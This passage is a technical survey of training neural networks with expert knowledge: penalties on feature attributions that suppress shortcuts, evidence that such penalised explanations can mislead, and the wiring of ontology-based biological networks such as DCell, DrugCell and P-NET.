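The attribution of a word is the drop in the predicted probability when the word is missing. Suppose a network gives a film review a 0.9 probability of being negative. The probability falls to 0.4 without the word "badly" and to 0.7 without the director's name, so the attributions are 0.5 and 0.2. Deleting a word can make the sentence ungrammatical, and the network may react to that rather than to the lost meaning. Du and colleagues therefore delete phrases of a fixed length and average over all the phrases that contain the word.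 In long documents they delete whole sentences.

Three losses use these attributions:

- The *confident explanation loss* adds up the absolute attributions of all words outside the rationale. If the annotator highlighted only "badly", the director's name adds 0.2.
- The *uncertain explanation loss* concerns a copy of the review without the highlighted words. It rewards the network if the probability of the correct label changes a lot, and if the remaining words have roughly equal attributions.
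- The *sparse explanation loss* applies to reviews that nobody has annotated. It adds up the absolute attributions of all the words, so that the network relies on few of them.

The second loss is

−|f(x) − f(x′)| − α·cos(e, q),

where x′ is the shortened review, f the probability of the correct label, e the normalised attributions and q a uniform distribution. Training minimises the prediction error plus weighted amounts of all three losses.

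Du and colleagues trained three kinds of network on 1,500 film reviews. They tested the networks on 200 held-out reviews and on two other film-review collections, one of 50,000 full reviews and one of 10,662 short texts. The table gives accuracy in percent, without and with CREX.

| Network | Held-out test set | Other full reviews | Short texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 93.7 → 93.8 | 74.3 → 78.4 | 60.7 → 63.2 |
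| Recurrent (LSTM) | 93.2 → 94.3 | 73.6 → 75.7 | 62.6 → 63.8 |
| Self-attention | 94.7 → 94.5 | 74.7 → 75.2 | 64.8 → 65.7 |

Accuracy on the held-out test set hardly changed, and each review there counts for half a point. All six results on new data improved, by 0.5 to 4.1 points. In a second experiment, on the appearance of beers, Du and colleagues removed test sentences about taste and smell, and CREX gained 0.2 to 0.8 points. The figures are averages of three runs without error bars, so the smaller gains could be due to chance.

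Attributions also moved closer to the rationales in every network. For the convolutional network on film reviews, the symmetric KL divergence between the two fell from 2.86 to 2.24. As with average precision for EYE, this mostly confirms that the penalty works as designed.

Not all of the improvement on new data comes from expert knowledge. Without rationales, the sparse loss alone raised the convolutional network's accuracy on the other full reviews by 1.4 points, out of a total gain of 4.1. Du and colleagues also tried adding the highlighted passages to the training data as extra short reviews. The convolutional network then reached 76.5% accuracy, a gain about half as large as CREX's, and the self-attention network reached 75.8%, better than with CREX.

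The convolutional network did about as well with 500 rationales as with 1,500, and leaving out some of the highlights did little harm. But when 10% of the highlights were wrong, accuracy on new data fell markedly. Too strong a penalty also lowered accuracy on new data, which Du and colleagues attributed to overfitting to the rationales.

### Penalising groups of features

Rieger and colleagues' contextual decomposition explanation penalization (CDEP) applies penalties to groups of features, because a single pixel rarely means anything but a group of pixels may show an object such as a sticking plaster. Contextual decomposition splits the output of every layer into a part β that comes from the chosen group and a part that comes from everything else. At the last layer, β is the importance of the group. The penalty is the absolute difference between this β and a target that the expert supplies,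 which is zero for a group the network should ignore.

The main experiment used 21,654 photographs of skin lesions from the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC). About half of the harmless lesions had a colourful patch next to them, and none of the cancers did, so an ordinary network learned to treat the patch as a sign that a lesion was harmless. Rieger and colleagues located the patches automatically by colour, so nobody had to draw masks by hand, and set the target for the patches' importance in the explanation to zero.

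On test images without patches, the AUC was 0.87 for the ordinary network and 0.89 with CDEP. Removing all images with patches from the training data gave 0.88. The penalty improved the AUC by only 0.01 over discarding the affected images, although it would matter more in a dataset too small to spare them.

The input-gradient penalty performed poorly, with an AUC of 0.75, but Rieger and colleagues had to train it with small batches and little tuning because memory was limited. In the 2022 *Typology*, a network trained with this penalty had an accuracy on skin images within 1.2 points of an unpenalised network's on both test sets, and CDEP did slightly worse than no penalty. The methods' ranking on this dataset evidently depends on how they are set up.

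Rieger and colleagues also noticed a shortcut they had not penalised: the rulers that doctors often photograph beside lesions that worry them. By a rough count, rulers appeared in 13% of the cancer images and 5% of the harmless ones. The network trained with CDEP used the rulers, as the ordinary network did.

Groups of features can express knowledge that no mask of single features can. In ColorMNIST, each digit has its own colour in the training data, and the test data invert the colours. The misleading colour lies on the pixels that form the digit, so a mask over them would also hide the shape. Rieger and colleagues gave single pixels a target of zero, because one pixel can show colour but only a group can show shape. Accuracy rose from 0.2% to 31.0%, while the input-gradient penalty left it at 0.2%. An accuracy of 31.0% is well above guessing (10%) but far below what a network achieves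 on ordinary digits.

### Priors on how attributions relate

Experts often know that two features are related without knowing how much either should count. *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (Erion, Janizek and colleagues, 2019) turns such knowledge into penalties without setting a target attribution for any feature. The paper uses the term "attribution prior" for any penalty on attributions, including the one from Ross and colleagues.

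They also replace the input gradient, which can be zero for a feature that matters. Suppose the output rises with slope 1 until x = 1 and stays flat afterwards. At x = 3 the gradient is zero, so a penalty on it has no effect, yet lowering x to 0 would change the output by 1. An older method, integrated gradients, averages the gradient between a reference value and the actual value, then multiplies the average by the distance between them. From 0 to 3, the gradient is 1 for a third of the way and 0 for the rest, so it averages 1/3. Multiplying by 3 gives the correct attribution of 1.

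The result depends on the reference, and there is often no obvious choice. With a black image as the reference, the method can never count black pixels as important. Erion and colleagues average over references drawn from the training data and call this method expected gradients. Computing the average exactly would be slow, but during training one random reference per case is enough, because the errors average out over many steps.

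Their gene-network prior penalises

Σᵢⱼ Wᵢⱼ(φ̄ᵢ − φ̄ⱼ)²,

where φ̄ᵢ is the average absolute attribution of gene i, and Wᵢⱼ is the strength of the link between genes i and j in a published network of gene interactions. Two linked genes with attributions of 0.9 and 0.1 and a link of strength 1 cost 0.64 per pair. If both have 0.5, they cost nothing. The prior shares credit among related genes, much as EYE shares weight among correlated features on its list.

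Erion and colleagues used this prior to predict, from patients' gene activity, how their leukaemia cells respond to drugs. The data covered 218 patients and 145 drugs, and no patient appeared in both the training and the test data. The prior improved predictions compared with the same network without it (p = 0.002 over ten retrainings of each). It did not significantly improve them when the gene network was randomly rewired (p = 0.23) or when the prior was applied to plain input gradients.

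The control with the random network is good evidence that the biological content helped. The p-values, however, account for variation between retrainings but not for the choice of the 40 or so patients in the test set. Erion and colleagues also found that the genes with high attributions belonged to more known biological pathways, which, as they point out, is to be expected from a prior that spreads credit among related genes.

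Another prior favours similar attributions for neighbouring pixels. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, it made a network much more robust to noise but lowered its accuracy on clean images from 93% to 85%. A weaker version kept accuracy at 92.5% but improved robustness only modestly. A different prior concentrates attributions on few features. When Erion and colleagues trained networks to predict ten-year survival from the records of only 100 patients, this prior gave higher accuracy than several standard penalties.

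### Comparing the methods

| Method | Attribution | What experts supply | Extra computation | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ross and colleagues | Input gradient | A mask of irrelevant features, for each case if needed | Derivative of a gradient | Decoy MNIST: 55% → about 96% |
| Du and colleagues (CREX) | Change in output after deletion | Highlighted relevant words for some cases | One prediction per deleted phrase or sentence | New film reviews: 0.5 to 4.1 points better |
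| Rieger and colleagues (CDEP) | Contextual decomposition | Feature groups with a target for each | One decomposition per group | Skin lesions without patches: AUC 0.87 → 0.89 |
| Erion and colleagues | Expected gradients | A relation between features, such as a gene network | Derivative of a gradient at random reference points | Better prediction of drug response |

There is dispute over which method needs the least computation. Rieger and colleagues' own timings on Decoy MNIST don't support their claim that CDEP is often orders of magnitude faster than gradient-based methods. A pass through the data took 17.1 seconds with CDEP, 17.8 with expected gradients and 11.2 with input gradients, and CDEP used the most memory.

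Erion and colleagues repeated the skin-lesion experiment and found that both gradient methods were faster and used less memory than CDEP when training the whole network. CDEP is fast when developers retrain only the last layers and compute the outputs of the earlier layers once in advance. It needs a separate computation for each group of features, so it suits a few large groups but is impractical for thousands of individual genes.

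### Results from 2025 and 2026

An input gradient describes a network only in the immediate neighbourhood of a training case. The swatches in the training images of Decoy MNIST come in just ten shades of grey, so a network could be insensitive to small changes around each of these shades and still tell them apart. Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025), in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, close this gap by penalising the largest gradient that occurs when the masked features vary within a given range:

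max over ‖ξ‖ < ε of ‖m ⊙ ∇f(x + m ⊙ ξ)‖.

Here m is the mask of irrelevant features, ⊙ multiplies entry by entry, and ξ is the variation, of size at most ε. Finding the exact maximum is infeasible for large networks. Ghitu and colleagues either estimate it by random sampling or a directed search, both of which can miss the worst point, or compute an upper bound on the maximum. They report results for the upper bound only on smaller networks.

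They report worst-group accuracy, the accuracy in the group of cases the model handles worst. On Decoy MNIST it was 22.4% without a penalty, 85.4% with the input-gradient penalty and 94.7% with the upper bound. On the skin lesions the figures were 51.7%, 63.0% and 71.5%, and random sampling did better still, at 78.2%. They also applied the method to BERT, a language model, by penalising gradients with respect to the numerical codes of misleading words.

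Ghitu and colleagues then deliberately damaged the masks. Masks that were too large did the most harm, since they also suppressed relevant features, while masks that were too small made little difference. The upper-bound version remained accurate when most of the masks were missing. The researchers advise developers to prioritize the quality of masks over their number, which fits what Du and colleagues found for highlighted words.

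Other recent work builds on the basic method. *Attribution-Guided Masking for Robust Cross-Domain Sentiment Classification* (2026) adds the squared attributions of suspicious words to the loss. *Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models* (2026) combines a penalty on attributions with training on inputs with small but harmful changes.

*Machine Learning from Explanations* (2025) argues that penalising wrong reasons doesn't necessarily teach a model the right ones, because nobody can list every mistake it might make. It also argues that removing a known misleading feature from the data is simpler and more effective than penalising its use. The ruler in the skin-lesion study supports the first point, and CDEP's small advantage over discarding images supports the second.

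In *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) compared the two approaches directly. They placed pictures of clothing on photographic backgrounds and added one of three shortcuts to the training images: a coloured square in a corner, a background that matched the type of clothing, or a colour cast over the whole image. The mask was the outline of the garment. They penalised some networks for attributions outside the outline, or for any mismatch between attributions and outline. Others also trained on copies of the images that showed only the garment.

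The copies raised accuracy on images with random shortcuts by up to 4.8 percentage points on average, while the attribution penalties raised it by at most 1.6. Their advantage was clearest for the corner square and for backgrounds that closely matched the clothing, because cutting out the garment removes both. It was smaller for the colour cast, which covers the garment too. None of the methods helped much when the shortcut was weak or absent.

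These gains are probably optimistic, since Dembinsky and colleagues chose the strength of each method by its accuracy on images with random shortcuts, and a developer usually doesn't have such images. The ranking was reversed for agreement with the mask. The attribution penalties raised the share of attribution inside the mask by up to 14 points on average, far more than they improved accuracy, while training on the copies raised that share only modestly.

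## When a penalised explanation misleads

In Dembinsky and colleagues' clothing study, attribution penalties improved the explanations far more than the accuracy. A model whose attributions match the experts' mask may therefore still compute its answers much as it would without the penalty. Attributions can change a great deal while predictions hardly change. *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods* (2018) found this when inputs were altered slightly.

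A penalised explanation can mislead for four reasons. Attributions describe a model's behaviour only near a particular input. The benefit of the penalty may come from regularisation in general, meaning any pressure that keeps a model from fitting its training data too closely, rather than from expert knowledge. The mask may be wrong or incomplete. Finally, the training data do not determine how strong the penalty should be.

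### Small gradients, continued reliance

Suppose a dataset codes two hospital sites as 0 and 1, and experts want the model to ignore the site. One model's output follows the S-shaped curve 1/(1 + e^(−20(x − 0.5))), where x is the site. The slope of this curve at both 0 and 1 is about 0.0009, so the squared-gradient penalty is below one millionth. Yet moving a patient from site 0 to site 1 raises the output from almost 0 to almost 1. A straight line between the same two outputs has a slope of about 1 and a penalty of about 1. Both models rely on the site equally, but the curve incurs almost no penalty.

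Heo, Piratla and colleagues (2023), in *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations*, prove a related result for Gaussian processes, a family of models in which the designer sets in advance how smooth the fitted function should be. Their model has two features, one of which is a shortcut, and its gradient for the shortcut must be zero at every training case. They prove a lower bound on how much the output still changes when the shortcut changes, and this bound grows with the size of the change and the expected roughness of the function. The gradient condition therefore protects the model only if the designer also makes the whole function very smooth, which can keep it from fitting the features that matter. The theorem covers only this two-feature setting, but a small neural network behaved the same way. Its class boundary did not depend on the shortcut near the training points but curved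 between them, until the researchers strongly penalised all the weights.

Their alternative is to vary the masked features and penalise the resulting prediction errors:

minimise ℓ(f(x), y) + α · max ℓ(f(x + ε ⊙ m), y),

where ℓ is the prediction error, m the mask of irrelevant features and ε any change of limited size. They tested it on four image tasks. The first was a harder version of Decoy MNIST, in which half of each image is a coloured decoy that gives away the label, and the decoy and the digit swap places at random. The second was to tell healthy from diseased plant leaves, with the background masked. The third used the skin-lesion photographs with coloured patches, and the fourth was to recognise objects in photographs. The table shows accuracy in percent for the first three.

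| Training | Digits, average | Leaves, worst group | Skin lesions, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 15.1 | 54.8 | 55.9 |
| Input-gradient penalty | 72.5 | 68.2 | 60.2 |
| Search for the worst change | 67.6 | 78.5 | 64.4 |
| Both | 96.9 | 76.7 | 67.5 |

On the digits, the input-gradient penalty reduced the typical gradient on the decoy to 0.0023, as intended, yet the network still got more than a quarter of the test images wrong. The gradients on the digit had shrunk too, so the decoy gradient was still about a quarter as large. A method that trains on guaranteed bounds for the worst change left a much larger decoy gradient, 6.7, but this was only a twentieth of the digit gradient. An attribution close to zero means little unless the attributions of the relevant features are much larger.

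Varying the inputs has its own weakness when there are many irrelevant features. Heo and colleagues consider D irrelevant features that each equal the outcome, and one relevant feature that equals the outcome plus noise of variance 1/K. Linear regression trained with random changes to the irrelevant features gives the relevant one a weight of K/(K + D). For K = 10, this weight falls from 0.91 with one irrelevant feature to 0.10 with 90. Half an image contains hundreds of irrelevant features, which helps explain why the digits needed both methods.

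In a network with many layers, training can also lower the penalty by changing only the part of the network that the attribution method measures. Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024), in *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, trained a language model to classify film-review sentences as positive or negative, and penalised differences between its attributions and the words that annotators had highlighted. One version of the penalty used the attention weights of the top layer, which measure how much that layer draws on each word. Another used attention rollout, which combines the attention weights of all layers. They then measured agreement with the highlights using several attribution methods, including DecompX, which was not used in training. Agreement is the percentage chance that a highlighted word has a higher attribution than one that was not highlighted.

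| Training | Agreement: top layer | Agreement: rollout | Agreement: DecompX | F1, same source | F1, other film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 35.6 | 27.9 | 57.5 | 94.4 | 91.0 |
| Penalty on the top layer | 78.6 | 27.9 | 57.8 | 94.3 | 93.1 |
| Strict limit on rollout | 63.2 | 89.1 | 81.3 | 91.1 | 89.6 |

The penalty on the top layer more than doubled agreement there but left the other two measures unchanged. F1, a measure of classification accuracy, still rose on other film reviews, mainly because fewer of the 15 training runs turned out badly. When a strict limit on the rollout loss made the model rely on the highlighted words by every measure, F1 fell on all the datasets. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that greater reliance on these words probably did not cause the improvement. They studied only one model and one kind of task, so the conclusion may not hold for shortcuts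 as obvious as a coloured patch.

Dembinsky and colleagues found a similar pattern in images. When they penalised input gradients, agreement with the mask improved mainly for attribution methods that also use gradients. Agreement improved less, and less consistently, for methods that cover parts of the image or that fit a simple substitute model, as LIME does.

Medical images show most clearly that an explanation's agreement with experts can be separate from the network's behaviour. In *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019) trained networks to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays. In the training data, 90% of the pneumonia cases came from one camera position, while most of those in the test data came from the other. They measured agreement as the overlap between the experts' boxes and the pixels with the highest attributions,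 divided by the total area the two cover.

| Training | AUC | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Ross and colleagues' penalty | 0.21 | 0.11 |
| GradMask, another gradient penalty | 0.49 | 0.17 |
| ActDiff | 0.68 | 0.08 |

ActDiff penalises differences between the network's internal values for an image and for a copy with scrambled pixels outside the mask. On X-rays, it gave the best predictions, but its explanations agreed least with the mask. The network whose explanations agreed most did no better than guessing. Agreement and accuracy had risen together on artificial images with a shortcut in a fixed corner. Success on a test like Decoy MNIST is therefore weak evidence that a method will work on X-rays, where a difference between camera positions affects the whole image.

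### Irrelevant cues that help as much as human ones

Even a real gain in accuracy may not come from the experts' knowledge. Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, examined visual question answering (VQA), in which a model answers questions about a picture. Models often ignore the picture and give the usual answer to that type of question. The VQA-CPv2 dataset reveals when this happens because the usual answers differ between its training and test data.

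Two earlier methods, HINT and SCR, had used human attention maps to raise test accuracy by eight to ten points. HINT penalises a network when its gradients rank the regions of a picture differently from how people rank them. SCR penalises a network when the correct answer is more sensitive to an unimportant region than to an important one. Shrestha and colleagues retrained both after replacing each human importance score s with either 1 − s, which trained the networks to rely on irrelevant regions, or a random score. In one version, they drew new random scores for every pass through the data. The table gives average test accuracy over five runs.

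| Cues | HINT | SCR |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 48.2 | 49.1 |
| Irrelevant regions | 48.0 | 49.2 |
| Random, fixed | 48.1 | 49.1 |
| Random, redrawn on every pass | 48.1 | 49.2 |

The same network without either method scored 40.1. Significance tests found no difference between the kinds of cue (p ≥ 0.3). This doesn't prove that the cues are equivalent, but the largest gap between them was 0.2 points, compared with a gain of eight or nine points. The variants also got largely the same questions right, with about 90% of outcomes matching between networks with human cues and networks with worthless ones.

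Shrestha and colleagues attribute the gain to the methods interfering with how the network learns the usual answers. With human cues, training accuracy fell from 84.0% to 73.9% for HINT and 75.9% for SCR. On VQAv2, where the usual answers are the same in training and testing, both methods lowered accuracy on held-out questions from 64.4% to 61.3%. To test their explanation, the researchers added a loss term that pushed the scores of all answers, right or wrong, towards zero. With this term applied to a fixed 1% of the training data and no cues, the network reached 48.9% accuracy.

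Human cues improved the attributions somewhat, but the most influential region was among the three most relevant in only 30% of HINT's correct answers and 20% of SCR's.

Ying, Hase and Bansal (2022) responded with VisFIS, a method that passes the random-cue control. It trains a model to answer correctly from the important regions alone, to be uncertain when those regions are missing, to give unimportant regions low attributions, and to match human attributions. On CLEVR-XAI, a set of computer-generated scenes with exact masks, VisFIS raised accuracy under shifted answers from 36.8% to 43.8%. With random masks, accuracy fell to 33.3%. The pattern was the same on two sets of real photographs, with smaller gains.

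Some of the individual aims still got much of their benefit from regularisation. Training on the important regions alone added 4.1 points on CLEVR-XAI, but training on random regions added 2.3. Other methods do extract information from human masks, so Shrestha and colleagues' result is a finding about HINT and SCR on one dataset. If a method hasn't been tested against random regions, nobody can tell how much of its improvement comes from the masks and how much from regularisation.

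### Wrong and incomplete masks

Poor masks may also explain why human cues have a weak effect. In VQA, a detection program turns the picture into a list of objects, and developers mark an object as relevant if it overlaps the region people pointed to. Reich and Schultz (2024), in *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA*, checked whether the marked objects were the right ones. In GQA, a dataset with detailed descriptions of every picture, the usual procedure marked 5.4 objects per question, but only 2.6 matched the relevant object in content as well as position. For 70% of the training questions, the detector had missed or misidentified something needed for the answer. A network trained on such data may learn to answer "cow" while attending to an object the detector labelled as something else.

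The researchers repaired the training data by inserting the missing objects and marking only true matches. They then tested the networks on questions with shifted answers for which the detector had found everything relevant. VisFIS raised accuracy from 55.9% to 57.6% with the usual data and from 62.5% to 68.8% with the repaired data. A simple penalty on attention weights lowered accuracy by 0.7 points with the usual data but raised it by 3.6 points with the repaired data.

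The repair uses annotations that few datasets have, and it brought no consistent benefit on VQA-HAT, whose questions need common sense and refer less directly to objects. But the GQA results show that bad masks can hide a method's benefit. Automatic masks carry the same risk. In a preliminary experiment, *From Attribution to Action* (2025) found that masks from off-the-shelf segmentation programs can be imprecise and may lower performance.

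An accurate mask can also leave misleading differences in the images. Viviano and colleagues combined X-rays from two hospitals and masked out the edges, where differences between the hospitals were visible. Such a mask can't remove differences in contrast or texture inside the chest. Networks trained to ignore the edges can still rely on those differences, and may then respond to similar features at the edges when given whole images. The researchers suggest this as a reason for the weak link between agreement and accuracy.

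### No principled strength

As with Decoy MNIST, tuning λ on held-out data from the same source favours a penalty that is too weak. When Ferreira and colleagues chose λ this way for the rollout penalty, agreement with the highlighted words rose only from 27.9 to 28.7. As they raised λ towards 100, the explanation loss approached its minimum and the prediction error grew, but no value of λ stood out as the right compromise. Neither accuracy nor agreement on the original data predicted which trained models would do well on new sources.

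Researchers often avoid this problem by tuning on data in which the shortcut no longer works. Viviano and colleagues chose their settings on X-rays with the correlation reversed, and Heo and colleagues validated their digit networks on images with misleading decoys. Dembinsky and colleagues did the same, and add that selecting λ for agreement, or for reduced reliance on the shortcut, can change which method looks best. A developer who has enough shifted data to choose λ could also train on some of it, which might make the penalty unnecessary.

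### When constraints reduce the need for labels

Expert knowledge can still help in theory, and Pukdee, Sam and colleagues (2023), in *Learning with Explanation Constraints*, work out when. They treat the knowledge as a limit τ on how far a model's explanations may depart from what experts expect. The limit excludes some models, and fewer labelled cases are then enough to choose among the rest. In simplified form, their bound is

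true error ≤ E(τ) + 2R(τ) + 2√(ln(4/δ)/2n).

E(τ) is the error of the best model that satisfies the limit. R(τ) is the Rademacher complexity of the models that satisfy it, which measures how well they can fit random labels. The number of labelled cases is n, and the bound holds with probability 1 − δ. A tighter limit lowers R(τ), but it raises E(τ) if it excludes the most accurate models. The full bound adds a margin to τ because experts can check explanations for only a sample of cases.

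For linear models, Pukdee and colleagues assume that the inputs are spread evenly over a sphere and that experts know the direction of the correct weights to within an angle τ. Their formula then multiplies the usual complexity by

p·sin τ + (1 − p)/2, with p = erf(√d · sin τ/√2),

where d is the number of features and erf is the standard error function. With 100 features and an angle of 0.1 radians (about six degrees), the factor is 0.23. Since complexity falls with the square root of n, that is worth about 19 times as many labelled cases, as far as this term goes. But few experts could specify the direction of 100 weights to within six degrees. A mask that says "ignore these four columns" contains much less information.

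The assumptions are even stricter for networks with one hidden layer of m nodes. The network's gradients must stay within τ of a reference network's gradients almost everywhere, which a penalty at the training cases does not guarantee. The bound improves on the standard one only if τ < 2B/(3m), where B limits the total size of the output weights. With B = 10 and m = 100, τ must be below 0.067.

The theory also allows for results like those of Shrestha and colleagues. An arbitrary constraint can shrink R(τ) as well as a true one can, and the truth of the constraint matters only through E(τ). An arbitrary constraint can therefore help as long as it leaves some good models available.

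Pukdee and colleagues' experiments fit the theory, and the gains were clearest when labels were scarce. In two text-classification tasks, they took imperfect gradient information from simple rules, such as one that looks for the word "delicious" in a restaurant review. Their method alternates between finding a model that satisfies the constraint and stays close to the current model's predictions on unlabelled data, and training the next model on the labels and the constrained model's predictions. It beat an ordinary penalty in most settings. In a simulation with small networks, it was also better at keeping the gradients right on new cases.

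### Testing what the model relies on

Removing the forbidden feature is the most direct test of whether a network still uses it. Dembinsky and colleagues showed their networks the garment without the shortcut, and the shortcut without the garment. A network that has stopped using the shortcut should do well on the first kind of image and no better than guessing on the second. Both accuracies matter, because the gap between them can widen even while the network gets worse at recognising garments. Training on cut-out garments most reliably shifted the networks towards relying on the garment, while the attribution penalties had smaller and less consistent effects. Removal can produce images unlike any in the training data, so accuracy may fall partly because the images are unfamiliar. Heo and colleagues reduced this risk in the leaf study by filling the background with the average colour of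 the training images.

Another approach is to shift the feature's distribution. If the feature becomes random, a network that relies on it loses accuracy. If the feature's relation to the outcome is reversed, the network can do worse than guessing. The AUC of 0.20 in the pneumonia study, well below the 0.5 expected from guessing, is therefore clear evidence that the network relied on the feature.

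Worst-group accuracy is harder to interpret. On the skin lesions, the input-gradient penalty raised accuracy on harmless lesions without a patch from 55.9% to 67.1%, but lowered accuracy on cancers from 79.6% to 63.2%. No cancer image has a patch, so these two groups make up all the images without one. The average of the two accuracies fell from 67.8% to 65.2%. The network called more lesions harmless without getting better at telling them from cancers, so it would miss more cancers in a clinic. Combining Heo and colleagues' two methods gave an average of 70.0%. A more direct test would paste patches onto images of cancers and count how many predictions change.

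Training with a random mask shows whether the content of the knowledge matters, as the shuffled list did for EYE. The comparison also needs a model trained without any mask, because a random mask can harm the model and make the real mask look better than it is. Shrestha and colleagues also recommend reporting training accuracy, because a large drop in it suggests that a method works by interfering with learning.

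Faithfulness scores measure whether an explanation reflects what the model uses, so an explanation that correctly points to a shortcut still scores well. In one of Dembinsky and colleagues' settings, a combined method based on VisFIS improved accuracy, reduced reliance on a corner square and moved the attributions towards the garment, but faithfulness fell. They interpret this to mean that the explanation changed more than the model did.

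In *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026) report a similar split for brain scans. Their penalty discourages attributions from changing when an image is flipped or cropped, and it uses no expert mask. The share of attribution inside the tumour rose from 11% to 18%. Of three faithfulness scores, one improved, one got worse and one stayed the same. They used one random seed and drew no conclusions from small differences.

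Using ordinary data to test what a model relies on also has limited use. Ying and colleagues measured how well their networks performed when given only the important regions, and how stable the answers were when unimportant regions changed. Across a large set of models, ordinary accuracy correlated at 0.86 with accuracy under shifted answers, and adding the reliance measures did not improve the prediction (0.85). A model can pass such tests and still fail when the shortcut stops working, so developers need at least some test cases where the shortcut doesn't work.

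## How an ontology is turned into a network

In an ontology-shaped network, the designer chooses which links exist before training, and training cannot add more, whereas penalties on attributions don't restrict the links. In *Visible neural networks for multi-omics integration*, Selby, Jakhmola and colleagues (2025) reviewed 86 recent papers that build networks this way and found no standard terminology, software or benchmarks.

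### The construction, step by step

The procedure turns an ontology into a stack of layers, with genes at the bottom and the most general term at the top. Sada Del Real and Rubio (2023), in *Discovering the mechanism of action of drugs with a sparse explainable network*, describe it in detail for SparseGO, a network that predicts how cancer cells respond to drugs.

1. Choose the terms and relations. The Gene Ontology has separate branches for processes, molecular functions and locations in the cell, and a designer usually takes one of them.
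2. Attach each measured gene to the terms that list it directly. Its signal reaches the more general terms through the links between terms.
3. Remove terms that are too small or too similar to their subterms. One version of SparseGO kept a term only if it had at least five genes and at least ten that its subterms lacked. When a term goes, its subterms and genes move to its parents, so no gene loses its path to the top.
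4. Assign the remaining terms to layers. A term without subterms goes into the first layer above the genes, and any other term goes one layer above its highest subterm.
5. Insert placeholder nodes. A term may have a parent several layers up, but ordinary layers only connect to their neighbours. A chain of placeholders carries the signal across the gap.
6. Build a link mask C for each pair of neighbouring layers. The entry Cⱼᵢ is 1 if the ontology links node i to node j above it, and 0 otherwise.
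7. Train the network with the masked weights. Each layer computes

a′ = σ((C ⊙ W)a + b),

where a holds the values of the layer below, W the weights and b the constants, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. A forbidden weight has no effect on the output. The derivative of the loss with respect to that weight is therefore zero, and the prediction error never changes it.

Several of these steps involve judgement. The ten-gene rule removes a parent that adds only three genes to those of its subterms, even if biologists consider it a separate concept. Placeholders are also optional. *A systematic review of biologically-informed deep learning models for cancer* (Wysocka et al., 2023) describes "knowledge-primed" networks, which don't need placeholders because their links may skip layers. Their nodes are genes and proteins, and their links are documented cases of one regulating another.

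Many designers give each term several nodes, because one number may not be enough to describe a complex process. With six nodes per term, every 1 in the mask between two term layers becomes a six-by-six block of ones, which allows 36 weights. Almost all entries of a real mask are still zero, so SparseGO saves memory and time by storing only the permitted weights. This let Sada Del Real and Rubio raise the number of input genes from about 3,000 to about 15,000.

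### A network with four genes

Take two specific terms, "base-excision repair" and "mismatch repair", and the general term "DNA repair" above them. The genes OGG1 and UNG belong to the first specific term, and MSH2 and MLH1 to the second. The mask between genes and specific terms is

| | OGG1 | UNG | MSH2 | MLH1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base-excision repair | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Mismatch repair | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

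and the mask between the specific terms and "DNA repair" is (1, 1). Suppose the weights in the first layer are

| | OGG1 | UNG | MSH2 | MLH1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base-excision repair | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.3 | −0.4 |
| Mismatch repair | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.6 | −0.5 |

and the weights in the second layer are 2 for base-excision repair and 1 for mismatch repair. All constants are zero, and σ replaces negative values with zero. An input of 1 means that the gene has a mutation. For a tumour with mutations in every gene except UNG, the input is (1, 0, 1, 1), and the forward pass is:

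- Base-excision repair: 0.5·1 + 0.8·0 = 0.5
- Mismatch repair: 0.6·1 − 0.5·1 = 0.1
- DNA repair: 2·0.5 + 1·0.1 = 1.1

A final S-shaped function converts 1.1 into a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−1.1)) ≈ 0.75 that, for instance, the tumour has spread. Without the mask, each of the two specific nodes would also have received input from the other's genes, and their values would have been 0.4 and 1.0.

If a fifth gene belonged to "DNA repair" but to neither specific term, it would need a placeholder. The first mask would gain a column for the gene and a row for the placeholder, with a single 1 where they meet, and the second mask would become (1, 1, 1).

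### What the wiring guarantees

Because of the mask, a node's value depends only on the genes of its term and of that term's subterms. In the example, a mutation in MSH2 can't alter the value for base-excision repair, whatever the weights. Genes in different branches can interact only at a term above both of them. If two genes share no term except the one at the top, the network must combine their effects there, and a biologist can learn almost nothing from that node's name.

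The mask does not guarantee that a node's value measures the process it is named after. The training loss depends only on the final prediction, so the value 0.5 need not reflect the amount of base-excision repair in the cell. Halving both permitted weights into that node and raising the weight out of it from 2 to 4 would lower its value to 0.25 but leave the output at 1.1.

The wiring also contains less knowledge than the databases. Reactome, a database of biological pathways, records individual reactions with their inputs, outputs and controlling molecules. Thapa and colleagues point out that builders often keep only the hierarchy of pathway names and the set of genes in each pathway. Such a network has to learn from the data whether a gene promotes or blocks a process.

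### DCell, DrugCell and P-NET

Three networks made the approach well known: DCell (Ma and colleagues, 2018, *Using deep learning to model the hierarchical structure and function of a cell*), DrugCell (Kuenzi, Park and colleagues, 2020, *Predicting Drug Response and Synergy Using a Deep Learning Model*), and P-NET (Elmarakeby, Hwang and colleagues, 2021, *Biologically informed deep neural network for prostate cancer discovery*).

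| | DCell | DrugCell | P-NET |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Gene Ontology, 2,526 cell subsystems | Gene Ontology, 2,086 processes | Reactome, about 3,000 pathways |
| Input | Deleted yeast genes | Mutations in 3,008 genes, and the drug's structure | Mutations and copy-number changes in 9,229 genes |
| Prediction | Growth | Response of cancer cells to a drug | Primary or metastatic prostate cancer |
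| Data | About 12 million measurements | 509,294 pairs of cell line and drug | 1,013 tumours |
| Accuracy | Nearly that of laboratory measurements | Rank correlation 0.80 | AUC 0.93 |
| Against an unconstrained network | About equal | No significant difference | Better, clearly so with few samples |

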